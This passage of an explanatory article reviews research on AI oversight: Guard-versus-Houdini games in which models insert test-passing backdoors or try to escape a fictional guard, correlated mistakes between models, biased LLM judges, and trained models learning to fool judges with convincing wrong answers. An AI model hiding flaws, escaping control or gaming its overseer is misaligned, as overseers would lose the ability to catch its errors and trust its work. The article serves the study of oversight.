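| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Win the judge over | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Add a flaw that passes the program's tests | Both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
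| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Escape | The Guard | 9.4% |

Each model has two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning:

p(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard wins 50% of games when the ratings are equal and about 91% when it is 400 points ahead. The researchers measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers.

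They then fitted a curve relating general rating to game rating. In their model, the curve starts flat, because a player needs some minimum ability to play at all. It then rises in a straight line and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players.

The success rates in the table take into account the option of using a chain of overseers. Suppose a Guard has an 800-point lead in game rating over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general capability adds one game point in both roles. A Houdini that is 800 points more capable than the Guard cancels that lead, so the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the Houdini, each overseer has a 400-point lead and wins 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. Four steps raise this to 88%, but eight lower it to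 87% because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal capability, a single step appears to work best.

The estimates at 400 points are rough because the strongest model in the experiment was only 274 points above the weakest, so Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond the data. A judge that picked a debater at random would win half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The Houdinis were also playing an assigned role, and a model with real reasons to evade oversight might behave differently.

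### When the overseer is ahead

Engels and colleagues leave stronger overseers out of their theory because they consider oversight "unnecessary" when a trusted Guard is stronger than the model it oversees. But under their formula, a stronger Guard can still lose often. Suppose a Guard wins half its games against an equally capable Houdini, and its general rating then rises by 200 points. If each of those points adds a full point to its game rating, it wins 76% of the time. If each adds half a point, it wins 64%. If its game rating has already leveled off, it still wins only half.

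It also matters whether the capability gap comes from a stronger overseer or a weaker model being overseen. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Guard (the overseer) did better. But the rating of the Houdini (the model being overseen) hardly changed with its general capability, so an older Houdini would be about as hard to oversee as a newer one.

Weaker Houdinis lost more often in Backdoor Code, mainly because they failed to write a backdoor that worked. When a backdoor did work, the general capability of the model that wrote it made no difference to whether Guards noticed it. A flaw that a weak model hides on purpose may therefore be hard to see, even though weak models' honest mistakes tend to be easy to see.

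A later auditing test also gives little support to the idea that weaker agents are easier to oversee. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 read the logs of seven AI agents and judge whether each had behaved acceptably. On one set of tasks, its verdicts matched the reference for 62% of the logs by Qwen2.5-7B, 57% by Qwen2.5-72B and 58% by GPT-4o. The highest match was 72%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger agent from the same developer as the judge.

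Three leading models, including Opus 4.5 itself, read each log three times, and their majority vote served as the reference. Opus often disagreed with this panel even though it was a member, and any mistake that most of the panel made was treated as correct.

One likely reason for the poor results is that a judge has to keep track of many conditions at once. In an example from the paper, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. A judge can easily check the budget and overlook the date. The researchers had the model extract simple facts from the log and used a conventional program to check the rules, which improved accuracy by 16.6% on average across their tests. With this help, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter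 agents more than 90% of the time, so a better procedure can evidently compensate for a judge being much smaller than the agents it checks.

### Mistakes that both models make

Suppose a weaker model makes a mistake on 20% of its tasks, and its overseer misses 30% of mistakes. If the overseer is equally likely to miss each mistake, undetected mistakes remain in 6% of tasks.

Now suppose half of the mistakes come from misconceptions that the overseer shares, and it misses all of these. These mistakes affect 10% of tasks, and the overseer misses mistakes from the other half on another 3%, so 13% of tasks have undetected mistakes. Adding a second overseer with the same misconceptions lowers this only to 10.9%. If all the misses were independent, a second overseer would lower the rate from 6% to 1.8%.

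The 30% in this example has to come from mistakes other than the old model's own, such as ones that testers planted or ones that an unrelated model made. A developer that tested the overseer on the old model's mistakes would find that it missed 65% of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers' measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

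CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give to every option, not just their final choices.

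The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) more simply measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 60% on one leaderboard, where random choices would give 33%, and 42% on another, where they would give 13%. Coming from the same company added 2 to 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8 where the researchers could check it. More accurate models agreed more even after allowing for these factors. The closely related Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong.

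More recent figures are at least as high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Some of this agreement may not be error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for shared mistakes, and mentions a question where all four models chose D but the answer key gives B.

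These percentages can also overstate the danger when a model oversees its predecessor. Suppose an old model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its successor gets 5 wrong, including 4 of the same ones. If they choose the same wrong option on 3 of those 4, they agree on 75% of the questions that both get wrong, but the successor shares only 3 of the old model's 20 mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects this better, because it divides by all cases where at least one model is wrong. In this example, that gives 3 out of 21, or 14%.

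When an overseer is much more capable than the model it checks, the two share fewer mistakes, even if the ones they still share are very similar. The number of mistakes the overseer misses doesn't fall as much, because a persuasive solution can lead it to accept an answer it would not have given itself.

### What shared mistakes do to grades

Kim and colleagues also had the most accurate model from each company or model family grade the other models, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. Every grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underestimated the accuracy of better models.

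Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, an old one answers 70 correctly, and 68 of these are the same questions. Both are wrong on 8 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 5 of them, so their answers match on 73 questions. If the new model grades the old one against its own answers, it gives a score of 73 instead of 70. If the old model grades the new one the same way, it also gives a score of 73, but the correct score is 90. Grading a predecessor is much safer than grading a successor, although an error of 3 points can still matter in a close comparison.

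Goel and colleagues found a case where the bias reversed the ranking of two models. Judging written answers, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The judge may accept these models' wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, and it may also favor a familiar style.

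### Training a model against its overseer

Overseeing a model is harder when the overseer's scores are also used to train it, because training removes the mistakes the overseer catches and leaves the ones it misses. The counts below are invented. They assume 10,000 answers and an overseer whose catch rates stay at 90% for obvious mistakes and 10% for subtle ones.

| | Before training | Obvious mistakes mostly gone | Subtle mistakes also more common |
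|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 1,500 | 150 | 150 |
| Subtle mistakes | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Caught | 1,400 | 185 | 285 |
| Missed | 600 | 465 | 1,365 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 70% | 28% | 17% |

In the middle column, the model has improved, but the overseer catches 28% of its mistakes instead of 70%. In the last column, the model has also learned to make subtle mistakes more often, because the overseer usually scores them as highly as correct answers, and more mistakes get through than before training. Testing the overseer on ordinary answers would have given a catch rate of 70%, which greatly overstates the protection.

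Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this with overseers that were mostly larger than the models they trained. Wang trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, using a fixed judge that rewarded answers it marked correct. The judge didn't see the answer key and gave its verdict without reasoning first. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of unseen problems before this training.

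| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Trained model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Even the best judge, about 15 times the size of the model it trained, went from rejecting 84% of wrong answers to rejecting 53%. The wrong answers it accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, a slightly larger trained model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

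The lack of improvement under the best judge isn't entirely due to the judge. When Wang rewarded truly correct answers instead, the 0.5-billion-parameter model still made no clear progress, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points. But these rewards didn't produce the steep falls in accuracy that occurred under weaker judges.

The judge's quality may matter more than the capability gap between it and the model it oversees. In one comparison, the pair with the wider gap had the less accurate judge, and the trained model learned to fool that judge 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 pairs of models, judges that were better at the start were fooled less in the end. With so few pairs, however, Wang could not formally separate the effect of quality from that of the gap.

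Results for judging stories are also mixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that judges larger than the story-writing model trained it better than smaller ones did. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on existing stories, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight comparisons. The standard in these comparisons was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite with its small judges, since models exploited reasoning judges less severely than non-reasoning ones. The studies trained their judges differently, so neither settles whether reasoning helps, but a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to predict how well it will train another model.

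### Bringing in a stronger overseer later

Even if a predecessor is no longer in training, its developer may have trained it against an older overseer, and a new overseer may also miss the mistakes that remained after that training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 57% of the smaller model's wrong answers before the training and 77% after. Judges from two other model families also accepted wrong answers more often. Even when judges from all three families had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%.

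Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning. When a similar model reasoned normally, it got 84% of problems right, which left few wrong answers to approve, and its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 points.

Generating many answers and keeping the one the overseer rates highest also favours convincing mistakes, even without training. Zhou found the same pattern in code and competition mathematics.

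Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging was the most effective remedy, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution without committing first left the share at 72%.

Committing to an answer first works because an independent judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If the judge solves 93% of the problems that the other model gets wrong, it can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. Greater capability lowers this limit, so a successor's lead over its predecessor makes it a better overseer with this method. The method requires a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, which a story or a research plan doesn't have.

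### When each model checks its successor

Experiments show the same pressure when a weaker model oversees a stronger one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge to train a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics. The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell.

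They then had the stronger model also play a critic that argued against its own solutions. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without the critic. Accuracy reached 77.3% when rewards were based on the true answers. They limited the critic to 150 words because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, but letting the model reply to its critic in an added round made up for this.

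Bowkis and colleagues argue that a chain of overseers could approve a dangerous model even if no model in the chain is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research needed to assess a new model has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgment of it is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour in situations where nobody can safely test it. If developers train research models to win reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will be those that reviewers tend to miss.

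Shared errors make the problem worse when researchers combine the evidence. If ten independent studies look for a danger and each has a 50% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it because they share a false assumption, the chance that all ten miss it is over 10%. Studies by copies of one model are particularly likely to share such assumptions.

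Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too and that science corrects them over time, citing physicists' long belief in an invisible medium that carried light. But they worry that a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone corrected the assessment that had cleared it.

Another reply is that better oversight methods can improve the training signal. Kenton and colleagues describe their results as a positive update on whether debate is feasible, but those results come from mathematics problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can combine uncertain and related pieces of evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production.

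A developer could also hope that a more capable model will later find errors in its predecessors' research, which would be valuable if human reviewers had missed them. But the first model able to find the errors in a safety assessment may be the one that the assessment cleared. The developer would then be relying on that model's judgment to find out whether trusting it was a mistake.
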